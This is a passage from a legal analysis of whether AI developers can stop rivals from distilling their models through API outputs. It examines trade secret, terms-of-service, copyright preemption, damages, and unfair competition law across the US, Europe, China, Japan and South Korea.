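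- **Acquisition and knowledge.** The developer needs evidence that ties the accounts to the company, such as payments to the reseller, network addresses, or researchers who reused an account under their own names. Hiring a reseller to invent customers is itself good evidence that the company knew the means were improper.
- **Use.** If the company's model reproduces odd phrases from the hidden transcripts, this would suggest that it trained on them. Without such traces the developer depends on the company's files.

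A judge would probably let the claim over the transcripts go forward if the developer could identify the company, and would be more likely to dismiss the claim over the ordinary solutions.

That division greatly affects deterrence. Suppose the whole campaign saved the company $30 million. If the developer won on everything, a court could award that $30 million and add up to $60 million for willful and malicious conduct. The company could then pay three times its gain, so a one-in-three chance of paying that much would be enough to deter it. But if only the transcripts are secret, and they account for a tenth of the saving, the company would pay at most $9 million. The campaign would remain profitable even if the company were certain to lose in court.

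The developer could try to close the gap by proving its own lost sales, or by asking a court to order the company to stop offering the new model. Such an order could cost the company far more than $9 million, but only if the company does business where a court would enforce the order.

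## Terms of service: who is bound, and whether a ban on training rivals holds

To win a contract claim, the developer has to prove that the distiller agreed to its terms, broke them, and caused a loss by doing so. It doesn't have to own its model's answers or keep them secret. Often the distiller hasn't agreed to the terms, because someone else opened the account or collected the data. Developers' own terms also limit what they could collect if they won.

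### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban customers from using their models to build rivals. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January and apply to individuals, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A separate agreement covers businesses and the API. Its May 2025 version barred customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, lists a newer version of that agreement dated 1 January 2026.

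Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, bar customers from using Claude to develop a rival offering, including "to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, dated 23 March 2026, bar developers from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

OpenAI's clause restricts what customers do with the answers, even though OpenAI assigns ownership of the answers to them. Anthropic also assigns ownership, but its clause, like Google's, restricts the purposes for which customers may use the service itself. This difference matters when a distiller argues that copyright law overrides the ban.

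None of these clauses defines a competing model. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for sentiment analysis, sorting content and summarizing, but not general-purpose chatbots. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is the usual way to train a summarizing tool. OpenAI's business agreement is clearer. It allows customers to train models that classify data, provided they keep them in-house, and to customize OpenAI's own models. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. To avoid this, Anthropic's terms say that neither side counts as the drafter. A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot to sell against Claude would gain little from the ambiguity.

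Other promises are easier to enforce than a ban on training rivals. The developer can prove a breach such as a false registration from its own records, while training happens on the distiller's computers. OpenAI's business customers must give accurate account information, and may not resell access, trade API keys, get around rate limits or use the service outside supported countries. Anthropic bans unapproved resale and requires customers to help verify their identity. These promises also have ordinary business purposes, so a court is less likely to see them as attempts to suppress competition.

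### Clicking "I agree"

The terms bind a customer only if the customer accepted them. Clickwrap, where the customer ticks a box or presses a button beside the terms, is the safest method, and courts routinely enforce it. Courts are less likely to enforce terms when a company only puts a link on the page and treats use of the site as acceptance.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program by clicking a button. A link to the license appeared lower on the page, visible only if they scrolled down. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that they had not agreed to the license and so did not have to arbitrate their claims.

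Under the Ninth Circuit's test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The sites in that case put the notice in tiny gray type near a large "continue" button and did not tell users that pressing the button meant accepting the terms. A divided Ninth Circuit panel applied the test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). One ClassPass screen told customers that they agreed by "signing up", but its button was labeled "Continue", and the button on the next screen was labeled "Redeem now". The majority found that pressing these buttons did not clearly show agreement.

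These were consumer cases, and courts expect more of sophisticated businesses. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used a robot to query a database of website owners every day so that it could sell them services. Register.com showed its terms only with each answer, but the Second Circuit held that Verio was bound because it knew the terms and kept sending queries. The court compared Verio to someone who takes apples from a roadside stand every day after seeing, on the way out the first time, that they cost money. A distiller that keeps querying a model for weeks after reading a ban on distillation is in a similar position.

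In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, reviewed how AI companies get users to agree to their terms. Anthropic required users to accept its terms when they created an account, while ChatGPT showed a link on its home screen. Henderson and Lemley criticize courts for requiring so little to show agreement, but accept that any AI company could meet the requirement.

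A developer's terms are harder to enforce against people who use its model without an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public data from Facebook and Instagram, because the company had done so without logging in and Meta's terms for account holders did not cover that. A developer that lets anyone chat without logging in could lose a contract claim for the same reason. API customers, however, need an account and a key.

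### False names, resellers and shared datasets

A person who clicks "I agree" under a false name is still bound by the contract. Fraud lets the deceived developer either cancel the contract or enforce it, so the developer can still sue for breach. Under ordinary agency law, the terms also bind a company whose employee or contractor opened the account with its authority, even if the developer had never heard of the company. An engineer who opens an account on their own initiative may bind only themselves, unless the employer learns what they did and knowingly takes the benefit.

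It is less clear who is bound when a company buys access through a reseller. Authorized resellers pass the developer's terms on. Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, publishes a copy of OpenAI's agreement that includes the ban on training rivals, and Anthropic has imposed its own ban on customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. An unauthorized reseller breaks its contract with the developer, and its customers may not have agreed to any terms beyond the price.

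Suppose a Chinese AI company asks a reseller to open 1,000 accounts for it. The reseller is then probably acting as the company's agent, which makes the company a party to 1,000 contracts. If the reseller instead opens the accounts for itself and sells access to anyone who pays, the company may not be a party to any of them. Anthropic could sue the reseller, because its terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts and forbid them to help anyone else build a rival. But a small reseller probably could not pay for the harm a large AI company has caused.

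The developer could also sue the AI company for persuading the reseller to break its contract, a tort called interference with contract. The developer would have to prove that the company knew about the contract. A company that buys access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it would find that knowledge hard to deny. But when X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued over data scraping for both interference and breach of contract, copyright law defeated both claims as they applied to scraping.

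Published datasets leave an even bigger gap. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service do not "run with" a model's output, so a competitor who downloads conversations that a user has posted online has promised the developer nothing. Such collections are common. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small model, Alpaca, on answers from an OpenAI model, and later projects released much larger sets, including WildChat, which contains a million conversations with ChatGPT.

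OpenAI's business agreement bans customers from using output to train competing models. It defines "output" as what the service generates from the customer's own input, and specifies that answers generated for other users are not that customer's output. A company that trains only on someone else's published conversations would therefore apparently not break this clause, even if it has an account. OpenAI could close the gap with a broader definition. Microsoft's 2024 terms, for example, covered any "data from the AI services". But a broader definition would still not bind a rival that has no account.

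A company cannot safely create this gap for itself. If it pays a contractor to collect answers and post them online, the contractor is its agent, or the arrangement is at least evidence of interference with the contract. Both arguments require proof of an arrangement, though, and a company that merely finds a dataset doesn't need one.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a customer who clicked "I agree" can argue that the ban on training rivals is invalid. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to those copyright grants, such as the right to make copies, and contract law is state law. If a developer has no copyright in its model's answers, a distiller will argue that the developer can't use a contract to obtain equivalent rights.

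Most courts hold that the Copyright Act can preempt state-law claims over material that copyright does not protect. The Sixth Circuit has written that the statute's preemptive shadow is "notably broader than the wing of its protection". Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a state that gave someone control over them would undo that choice. Courts disagree, though, over whether enforcing a private promise gives anyone that kind of control.

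In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license restricting the use of telephone listings that it assumed had no copyright. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling the listings from thousands of directories, and sold them on disc to consumers for less than it charged businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, ignored the license's ban on commercial use, and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract affects only the people who make it. Anyone who had not bought the disc could still compile their own listings.

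*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) extended this to a ban on reverse engineering. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for design software under a license that prohibited users from taking the add-on apart. Baystate, a competitor, took it apart and built a similar product. The Federal Circuit upheld about $3.8 million in damages for breach of contract. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that because a state could not abolish the public's right to make fair use of copyrighted works, a company should not be able to do so by printing a few words on a package.

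The Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results in breach of Genius's terms of service. The songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics, so Genius could not sue for copyright infringement. The court treated the contract claim as a claim to control copying and held that the Copyright Act preempted it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

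Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, took a different approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X Corp. had sued over the copying and sale of posts that users had written on its platform. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would conflict with the aims of copyright law, even if the right they created was not strictly equivalent to copyright. He concluded that X was trying to build a "private copyright system" through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He added that the case did not involve an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties".

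California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, so the Ninth Circuit's position matters most, but it is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley list it only as a "perhaps" among the courts that reject *ProCD*, while the law professor Guy Rub, in a 2017 survey they cite, counted it among the courts that follow it. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. The nearest thing to a later decision about an AI model came in OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity, where the contract claims survived a motion to dismiss before the companies settled.

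A distiller's case for preemption resembles Google's case against Genius, because the developer, like Genius, has no copyright in the text and wants to stop someone from copying it for a commercial purpose. But Google displayed the lyrics to the public, which copyright law covers, while a distiller copies the answers to train on them. A developer can argue that the promise it wants to enforce concerns the purpose of the copying and not the copying itself, which is closer to ProCD's ban on commercial use. API customers also sign up and pay, sometimes large amounts, so a distiller looks more like Alsup's sophisticated party than an ordinary user of X does. The terms are still standard forms that nobody negotiates, though, and a judge could give that more weight.

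The wording of the clauses matters. Anthropic's and Google's resemble a condition of access, like a gym's rule that members may not coach private clients on its equipment. OpenAI's restricts what customers later do with text they own, so it is easier to describe as a substitute for copyright. A judge who looked past the wording would ask of all three whether the developer is selling a service on conditions or trying to control information.

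### Henderson and Lemley's argument, and a reply

Henderson and Lemley conclude that AI developers' terms of service are largely unenforceable. Developers probably hold no copyright in model weights or outputs, so the terms don't license anything and are only contracts. Courts in a growing number of jurisdictions refuse to enforce contracts that recreate copyright protection Congress withheld. Contracts also don't bind people who got the output from someone else. Henderson and Lemley expect the ban on training competing models to be the hardest term to enforce, because courts have further reasons to disfavor it. As evidence that the terms are weak, they note that by 2024 no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms, although people were openly breaking them.

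They do not welcome every consequence, because the terms some AI companies use to prohibit disinformation or sexual images made without consent would also be hard to enforce. They propose that legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those directly, instead of leaving this to companies' terms of service, which can also discourage good-faith research.

The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the terms are invalid, because a company may have other reasons not to sue a distiller. It may be unable to identify the distiller, or the distiller may be in another country or be an academic with little money. The company may also want to avoid explaining to a judge where its own training data came from.

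The best reply to their argument starts from Easterbrook's distinction. A developer's terms take nothing out of the public domain, because the answers did not exist until the customer paid for them. Anyone else may ask another model, hire people to write training examples, or use answers that a third party has published. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), the Supreme Court enforced a contract to pay royalties on an unpatented keyholder that any competitor could copy, so federal law does not forbid every promise about unprotected ideas. If developers can't sell access on conditions, they may also sell it to fewer people, which would hurt customers who have no interest in distillation.

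Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, relying mainly on *ProCD*, that licenses and terms of service can restrict training even where copyright law would allow it. This supports the reply, although they are concerned with AI developers who train on other people's work. Their argument would apply equally to a company that trains on a model's answers, but they treat the law as more settled than it is and give little weight to the courts that have rejected *ProCD*.

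Henderson and Lemley could answer that if all the frontier developers impose the same ban, a company that wants a frontier model's help can't avoid it, and the ban starts to work like a right against the world rather than a private promise. But the ban is not universal. Meta's Llama 2 license prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and Meta lifted the restriction in Llama 3.1. Companies willing to learn from a somewhat weaker teacher can use an open model. The argument that the ban is a private promise is therefore persuasive against a distiller that opened accounts itself, and more so if it lied to get them, but it does not help against the company that downloaded the dataset.

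### Competition law

Antitrust law usually lets a company choose its customers, but Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more suspicious of a company that will deal with anyone who promises not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a case to proceed in which customers alleged that LinkedIn had given better access to its data interface to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

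To win, a distiller would normally have to show that the developer has power over a market and that the ban harms competition more than it helps. Both would be hard to show, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and each could argue that nobody would pay to train a frontier model if rivals could copy its skills for the price of an API account. Similar clauses at all three do not prove an agreement between them. A ban that covered all competition would be harder to defend. Anthropic's clause mentions any "competing product or service", and a company that used Claude only to write ordinary code for a rival chatbot would have a better argument than a distiller.

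Copyright misuse prevents a company from enforcing a copyright while using it to suppress competition. It is a defense to a copyright claim, so it does little against a developer that sues only for breach of contract.

California is stricter about promises not to compete. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". California courts apply this almost without exception to employees. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that a restraint between businesses is void only if it harms competition more than it helps. Courts would probably uphold a ban on using one supplier's answers to train a rival model, because the customer can still build the model in other ways. A developer that enforced its terms against a customer merely for entering the AI business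 would have a much weaker case.

### European limits on contracts

Under the EU's Software Directive (2009), anyone with a right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works to learn the ideas behind it. Any contract term that takes this right away is void, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its 2012 *SAS Institute* ruling. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* accordingly ban reverse engineering only as far as the applicable law allows. Their ban on developing competing models has no such exception.

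The directive probably does little to help a distiller. An API customer has no copy of the model, and it is uncertain whether weights count as a computer program. Training a student model on a model's answers also goes beyond studying how the model works.

European law treats unprotected material almost the opposite way from *ML Genius*. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website against the airline's terms. The Court of Justice held that the EU's Database Directive limits contract terms only for databases that the directive protects. If neither copyright nor the special EU database right covered Ryanair's data, the directive left Ryanair free to limit use of the data by contract. A European court may therefore enforce a ban for the same reason a US court may refuse to, which is that the material has no protection. Ireland, whose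 law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms for European customers, is thus a relatively favorable place for the ban.

### The developers' own training data

Many people object that AI companies trained their models on content scraped from websites and now want to prevent others from doing the same to them. Henderson and Lemley note this too, and cite a report that OpenAI trained on videos from YouTube, which Google owns.

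"Unclean hands" is a weak defense for a distiller. A court can refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted wrongly, but the misconduct has to relate to the dispute, so a distiller usually can't rely on a wrong the plaintiff did to a newspaper.

The objection is stronger as a concern about precedent. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts in violation of its user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims, which is the argument a distiller would make against Anthropic. If courts everywhere adopt *ProCD*, developers will have stronger claims against distillers, but websites will also have stronger claims against developers.

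An AI developer can argue that its terms of service bind its API customers even though the terms of the websites it crawls don't bind it. The customers open accounts and click to accept, whereas its crawlers mostly read public pages without logging in, as Bright Data did. The developer could then win both kinds of case without contradicting itself, but only for websites that never asked for a login.

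### What a breach is worth

Contract damages are meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They are not meant to punish, and California doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone. The developer's loss is mostly the profit it would have made from customers who left for the distiller's model. The developer has to show that this loss was foreseeable and estimate it with reasonable certainty. The distiller will respond that those customers wanted a cheap model and would have left for another one anyway, and that the developer was paid for every answer.

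The developers' own contracts further reduce the damages they can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit covers "each party", so it protects a distiller as well as Anthropic, and it has no exception for breaking the ban on training rivals. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement protects OpenAI better, because it allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions. It still caps the total at 12 months' payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or guilty of willful misconduct, which would presumably include systematic distillation through false accounts. OpenAI's terms for individuals limit only OpenAI's liability, so individual users have less contractual protection than business customers.

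A developer might escape the damages cap in its own terms by proving fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, but that companies may limit what they owe for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic would therefore need to prove that the distiller broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the duty not to deceive.

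Contract damages could be small, as the hypothetical company from the trade secret example shows. It sent 20 million questions through 10,000 false accounts and saved $30 million in development costs, after paying $2 million in API fees at 10 cents a question. If its new model then takes customers who would have brought the developer $10 million in profit, and the developer persuades the arbitrator that 40% of that loss was due to abilities the model gained by distillation, the damages for lost profits would be $4 million.

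| Measure | Company pays | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid in the past 12 months | $2 million | $28 million |
| Developer's proven lost profit | $4 million | $26 million |
| The company's whole saving | $30 million | nothing |

Under either of the first two measures, distillation remains very profitable even for a company that is certain to lose. Taking away the whole saving would deter a company only if it was sure to be caught. The cap also depends on how many accounts the developer can trace. At about $200 per account, the cap would be $100,000 if the developer could tie only 500 accounts to the company.

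Courts rarely order the third measure, called disgorgement, for a breach of contract, because they generally accept that a company may break a contract and pay for the harm, even if it profits. The American Law Institute, a body that summarizes US law for judges, recognizes an exception for a deliberate, profitable breach where ordinary damages would not protect the injured side. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the Supreme Court relied on this reasoning to make Nebraska give up $1.8 million of its gains after it knowingly took more river water than an interstate agreement allowed. The exception fits well when a distiller lies to get access and then takes something whose loss is hard to measure. A developer could also argue that a cap on "damages" does not cover disgorgement, which is a different remedy. An arbitrator could accept both arguments, but little precedent would require it.

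An arbitrator would normally make the decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic require arbitration of most disputes with their customers. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private, and courts rarely overturn them for legal errors. A developer could therefore win on preemption without creating a precedent for others, and the public might never learn about the win.

Both companies keep the right to ask a court for an order, and an order against the model itself would hurt a distiller far more than damages. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that taking away the gains from wrongful training may in some cases require a remedy that covers the model. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the maker of a photo app to delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The agency acted under a law against deceptive business practices,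 and a private company suing over its contract does not have the agency's powers. In a private contract case, a judge found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then agreed in 2022 to pay $500,000, stop scraping, and destroy the data it had collected along with related code. Because hiQ consented, the judge did not have to decide whether LinkedIn was entitled to all of that.

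If the distiller did not consent to an order to destroy the student model, the developer would have to show that money could not repair the harm and that the order would be proportionate to the breach. The model may owe most of its abilities to the distiller's own data and engineering, so a judge would hesitate to have it destroyed. An order to stop selling it for roughly as long as distillation had shortened its development would be easier to justify, but would not affect weights already released to the public.

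Developers could avoid having to measure their losses by setting a fixed sum for distillation in their terms. California courts enforce such clauses, called liquidated damages, between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. X's terms set $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects without permission. At that rate, the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would cost $432,000. A developer would need to set a much larger sum to deter anyone, but a larger sum would look more like a penalty, which courts do not enforce. The developer would also have to exempt the clause from any cap on damages in its own terms.

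A developer can close accounts without going to court or proving loss. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, and its terms exclude any liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI can also suspend customers for violations. Acting quickly matters more than being certain of a violation. If the developer in the example had closed all 10,000 accounts after ten days instead of fifty, the company would have collected 4 million answers, not 20 million.

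## Unfair competition law: protecting investment without a property right

A contract binds only the people who made it, so a developer may have no claim against a company that bought its model's answers through an unauthorized reseller or downloaded them from a public dataset. Unfair competition law can reach such a company because it governs how businesses treat each other even without a contract. The information need not be secret or original. The developer's complaint is that it paid for the research and a rival is selling the benefit. US courts mostly regard that as ordinary competition, while courts in China and South Korea have awarded damages for similar conduct.

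### The news agencies

The idea that a rival may not "reap where it has not sown" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, Britain and France barred International News Service (INS) from sending reports over their cables. INS then copied war news by its rival, the Associated Press (AP), from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and telegraphed it west, where INS's newspapers could print it as early as AP's own members did.

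Copyright did not protect the news itself, but five justices ruled for AP. They called news "quasi property", meaning that AP could stop a competitor from selling it while it was fresh but could not stop readers from repeating it.

The dissenters' arguments in *INS v. AP* later prevailed in most of US law. Holmes wrote that a thing's value does not make it property, even if someone worked hard to create it. The only wrong he saw was that INS implied it had gathered the news itself, and he would have let it print AP's stories with credit. Brandeis stressed that INS had learned the news lawfully, from public bulletins and newspapers it had bought. He thought judges were poorly equipped to design a new right and should leave it to legislators. A distiller that buys API access under its own name is in much the same position as a newspaper reader, but one that signs up as 10,000 fake customers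 is not.

In *Cheney Brothers v. Doris Silk* (1929), Judge Learned Hand refused to stop a company from copying a competitor's silk patterns, though most patterns sold for only one season. He read *INS* as covering little beyond news. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the general federal common law on which *INS* rested, so the doctrine survives only in states that have adopted it, most notably New York. In 1995 the American Law Institute rejected a general rule against taking what a rival's investment has produced.

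### Hot news and model outputs

*National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997) set out what remains. Motorola sold a pager that showed the scores of games in progress, using reporters who followed the broadcasts. The Second Circuit held that federal copyright law leaves room for a narrow state claim over "hot news", and described when it would apply:

- The plaintiff spent money to generate or gather the information.
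- The information is time-sensitive.
- The defendant's use of it is free riding on the plaintiff's efforts.
- The two compete directly.
- Free riding by others would so weaken the incentive to produce the product that its existence or quality would be in serious danger.

The NBA lost because Motorola and its data supplier had paid to collect the scores themselves.

In *Barclays Capital v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), three investment banks sued a website that published their stock recommendations before the banks had finished telling their clients. The trial judge found hot news misappropriation and made the site delay its reports. Sack (2011), writing for the appeals court, held that copyright law preempted the claim. Cahill's *Second Circuit Holds Financial Firms' Claim for "Hot News" Misappropriation Preempted* (2011) explains the court's reasoning that the banks were making news rather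 than breaking it, which gave them no right to control who reported it. According to the law firm White & Case, the court also treated the conditions listed in the NBA case as a comment on a hypothetical case, which later judges need not follow. Foley's *Second Circuit Reverses Injunction Against Dissemination of Time-Sensitive Financial Information* (2011) concluded that hot news claims had survived but would be hard to win.

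A frontier developer could show that its answers cost money to generate and that a rival chatbot competes with it. The other conditions are much harder to meet. One is that the information must lose its value quickly. A basketball score loses most of its value overnight, but a worked solution to a programming problem can train a student model a year later. The developer could reply that its lead over rivals is short-lived, since a frontier model may be ordinary within months, but that stretches the test, which applies to the information itself.

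It is also doubtful that distillation is free riding. The distiller paid the developer's price for each answer, unless it used free or stolen access. The developer also resembles the banks more than AP, because it composes the answers itself, while AP gathered facts about the world. The danger to the product is doubtful too, since developers kept releasing stronger models throughout the distillation campaigns they complain of.

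Preemption is a greater threat to an unfair competition claim than to a contract claim, because a developer that sues a stranger for taking text cannot allege a broken promise.

California courts have been more receptive to these claims than New York's. In *U.S. Golf Association v. Arroyo Software* (1999), a state appeals court stopped a software company from using golf handicap formulas that the association had spent years developing, and rejected the company's argument that federal law displaced the claim. A developer could argue that it, too, is protecting a costly method rather than a text. But the more a model's skill resembles a method, the more the claim resembles patent protection without a patent, which the Supreme Court refused to let Florida give boat hulls. California's unfair competition statute is no easier to use. Under *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), private plaintiffs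 can obtain only injunctions and the return of money or property in which they had an interest. A distiller has usually paid the developer, so there may be no money to return.

US lawyers therefore give unfair competition a minor role. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) describes state misappropriation claims as a supplement to trade secret and contract protection for datasets, subject to preemption. OpenEvidence's suit against Veracity Health, which included an unfair competition claim, settled.

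### Douyin v. Yiruike

Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law is a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. Judges use it against conduct that no specific article covers, and in 2025 they used it to protect an AI model.

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned a user's face into a comic character in real time. Its developers had trained the model on characters drawn by artists, paired with images of real people. Seven weeks later the camera app B612, run by Yiruike, introduced a "girl comic" effect with nearly identical results. Douyin sued in Beijing's Chaoyang District Court for more than RMB 5 million (about $700,000), alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition.

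The court first held that the structure and parameters of Douyin's model were a protected competitive interest, although they did not qualify under copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had spent heavily on data, training and adjustment, and that the resulting model had brought it users and income. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, by the US patent lawyer Aaron Wininger, describes the appeal ruling as probably the first of its kind in China.

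The court then had to decide whether Yiruike had used Douyin's model. The office for law-based governance of Beijing's Communist Party committee describes the evidence in its casebook *科技法治典型案例集* ("Typical Cases in Technology and the Rule of Law"). Technical experts found that the two models closely matched in structure, resolution, activation functions (which determine how signals pass between layers), and the data of the convolutional layers, which detect features in an image. The flaws in the pictures were also alike. Yiruike said an outside company had developed its effect independently, but Yiruike produced no adequate records of the training. The court inferred that Yiruike had copied the model, and awarded Douyin RMB 1.5 million plus RMB 100,000 in costs, about $220,000 altogether.

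The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the court reasoned that Yiruike had avoided the cost of drawing training data and training a model, and soon competed for the same users. The Supreme People's Court listed the case among its "typical cases", which guide lower courts but do not strictly bind them.

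Much of this reasoning would suit a developer whose model a rival has distilled, because a distiller also saves data and training costs and may take users soon after the original launches. The evidence would be quite different, however, because Yiruike lost on the ground that its model was almost identical to Douyin's. A student model has its own parameters and often its own structure, so comparing the two files would show differences and might even help the distiller. The ruling clearly protects against copied weights, but it is an open question whether it protects against a model that has only been trained on another model's answers.

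A distiller would also dispute what business ethics requires, since courts look to industry practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) and China's Ministry of Commerce both call distillation a widely accepted technique. In a 2024 case about an AI image platform whose users generated pictures of a protected character, a Chinese court found copyright liability but rejected the unfair competition claim. According to Mondaq, one ground was that the technology is neutral. Lawyers at CMS note another, that a court should not judge the same act under both copyright and unfair competition law. The Beijing casebook adds that Article 2 does not resolve every dispute over new technology, and that similarity arising from public techniques or lawful improvement should be legal.

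The court's handling of proof may be the most useful part of *Douyin* for a developer. Once Douyin had shown access and close similarity, Yiruike had to show that it had done its own work. If a Chinese court did the same in a distillation case, the developer could present its account logs and telltale phrases from the student model's output, and the distiller would have to disclose its training records or risk losing. A US plaintiff gets no such help at the start of a case, as xAI found.

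A second Beijing case shows how a license can help a developer even if the material is public. A data company recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it under an open license for noncommercial use only. Another company offered the 200 hours for download to attract members to its own site. The Beijing Internet Court found no copyright, because the arrangement was not original, and no trade secret, because the recordings were public. It still found unfair competition, because business ethics in the data trade included respecting the license, and awarded RMB 102,300. An AI developer would argue that its ban on training rivals sets a similar standard for the use of its model's answers. But its position is weaker because its terms usually give those answers to the customer, who may publish them.

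### China's data provision

Since 15 October 2025, developers have had a more specific rule to rely on. Article 13 of the revised law, in the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), forbids a business to use improper means, "such as fraud, coercion, circumvention or destruction of technical management measures", to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The rule applies only if the conduct also harms the other business and disrupts market competition. Wininger notes that the revision gives no guidance on distillation.

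The reference to fraud fits the developers' allegations well. *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act* (Feng, Deng and Xue, 2026) defines fraud as fabricating facts or concealing the truth to get data. It describes a case, decided before the revision, in which the company behind the website iDataAPI disguised its software as many real users of the social network Weibo and sold the data it collected. By the company's own figures, customers had made more than 2.1 billion calls to its interface. The Guangdong High People's Court upheld damages of RMB 20 million, partly because the company refused to produce its financial records. A distiller that runs thousands of false accounts works in much the same way.

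Feng and colleagues also report the legal scholar Kong Xiangjun's view that the protective measures need not be technically advanced. Even a notice forbidding automated collection may be enough. On this view, the regional blocks and account checks that US developers use would easily qualify.

It is less clear that a model's answers are data the developer "lawfully holds". Weibo's posts were on its servers before anyone copied them, whereas a model's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. The developer does hold the model's weights, but a distiller never obtains them. The developer could rely on the copies of answers it keeps in its logs, or argue that being able to produce the answers at will is equivalent to holding them. The distiller would cite a ruling that Feng and colleagues describe, in which the Guangzhou Internet Court refused to protect a game company's raw player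 data because the players had taken the leading part in creating it. A customer who writes the prompts can make the same argument about the answers, although the developer invests far more in each answer than a game company does in a player's record.

Even a developer that won would probably recover too little to deter distillation. The law bases compensation on the owner's losses or the infringer's profits. Courts can multiply that sum by up to five for serious, intentional theft of trade secrets, but not under Article 13. Regulators can add a fine of up to RMB 5 million. The hypothetical company that saved $30 million by using 10,000 false accounts would therefore lose at most about $30.7 million, if the court counted the whole saving as profit. It would have a financial reason to stop only if its chance of having to pay were at least about 98%, assuming a Chinese court would hear a foreign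 developer's claim.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan created a similar rule earlier. Since July 2019 its Unfair Competition Prevention Act has protected "shared data with limited access", which is technical or business information that a company supplies to specific customers as a business, has accumulated electronically in significant quantity, and controls by electronic means such as passwords. A rival may not acquire this data by theft, fraud, duress or other wrongful means, or use what it acquired that way. The legislature had in mind products such as maps, sensor readings and market data, which companies cannot easily protect as trade secrets because they sell them to many subscribers.

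A developer of a frontier model would have trouble identifying the data that the law protects. It accumulates its weights electronically but doesn't supply them to customers, and the answers it does supply are not accumulated before the customer asks. A company that sold subscribers a finished collection of a million worked solutions would have a much better claim. Japan also limits liability after a wrongful taking. Under the economy ministry's guidelines, training on the data is a use, which can be unlawful, but selling a resulting model is not unfair competition if the model can no longer be equated with the original data. A developer might therefore be able to stop further training but not sales of the student model.

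Japanese developers can't easily fall back on general tort law. In a 2011 case about North Korean films, Japan's Supreme Court held that using a work that copyright law doesn't protect is normally not a tort, unless it harms some separate interest.

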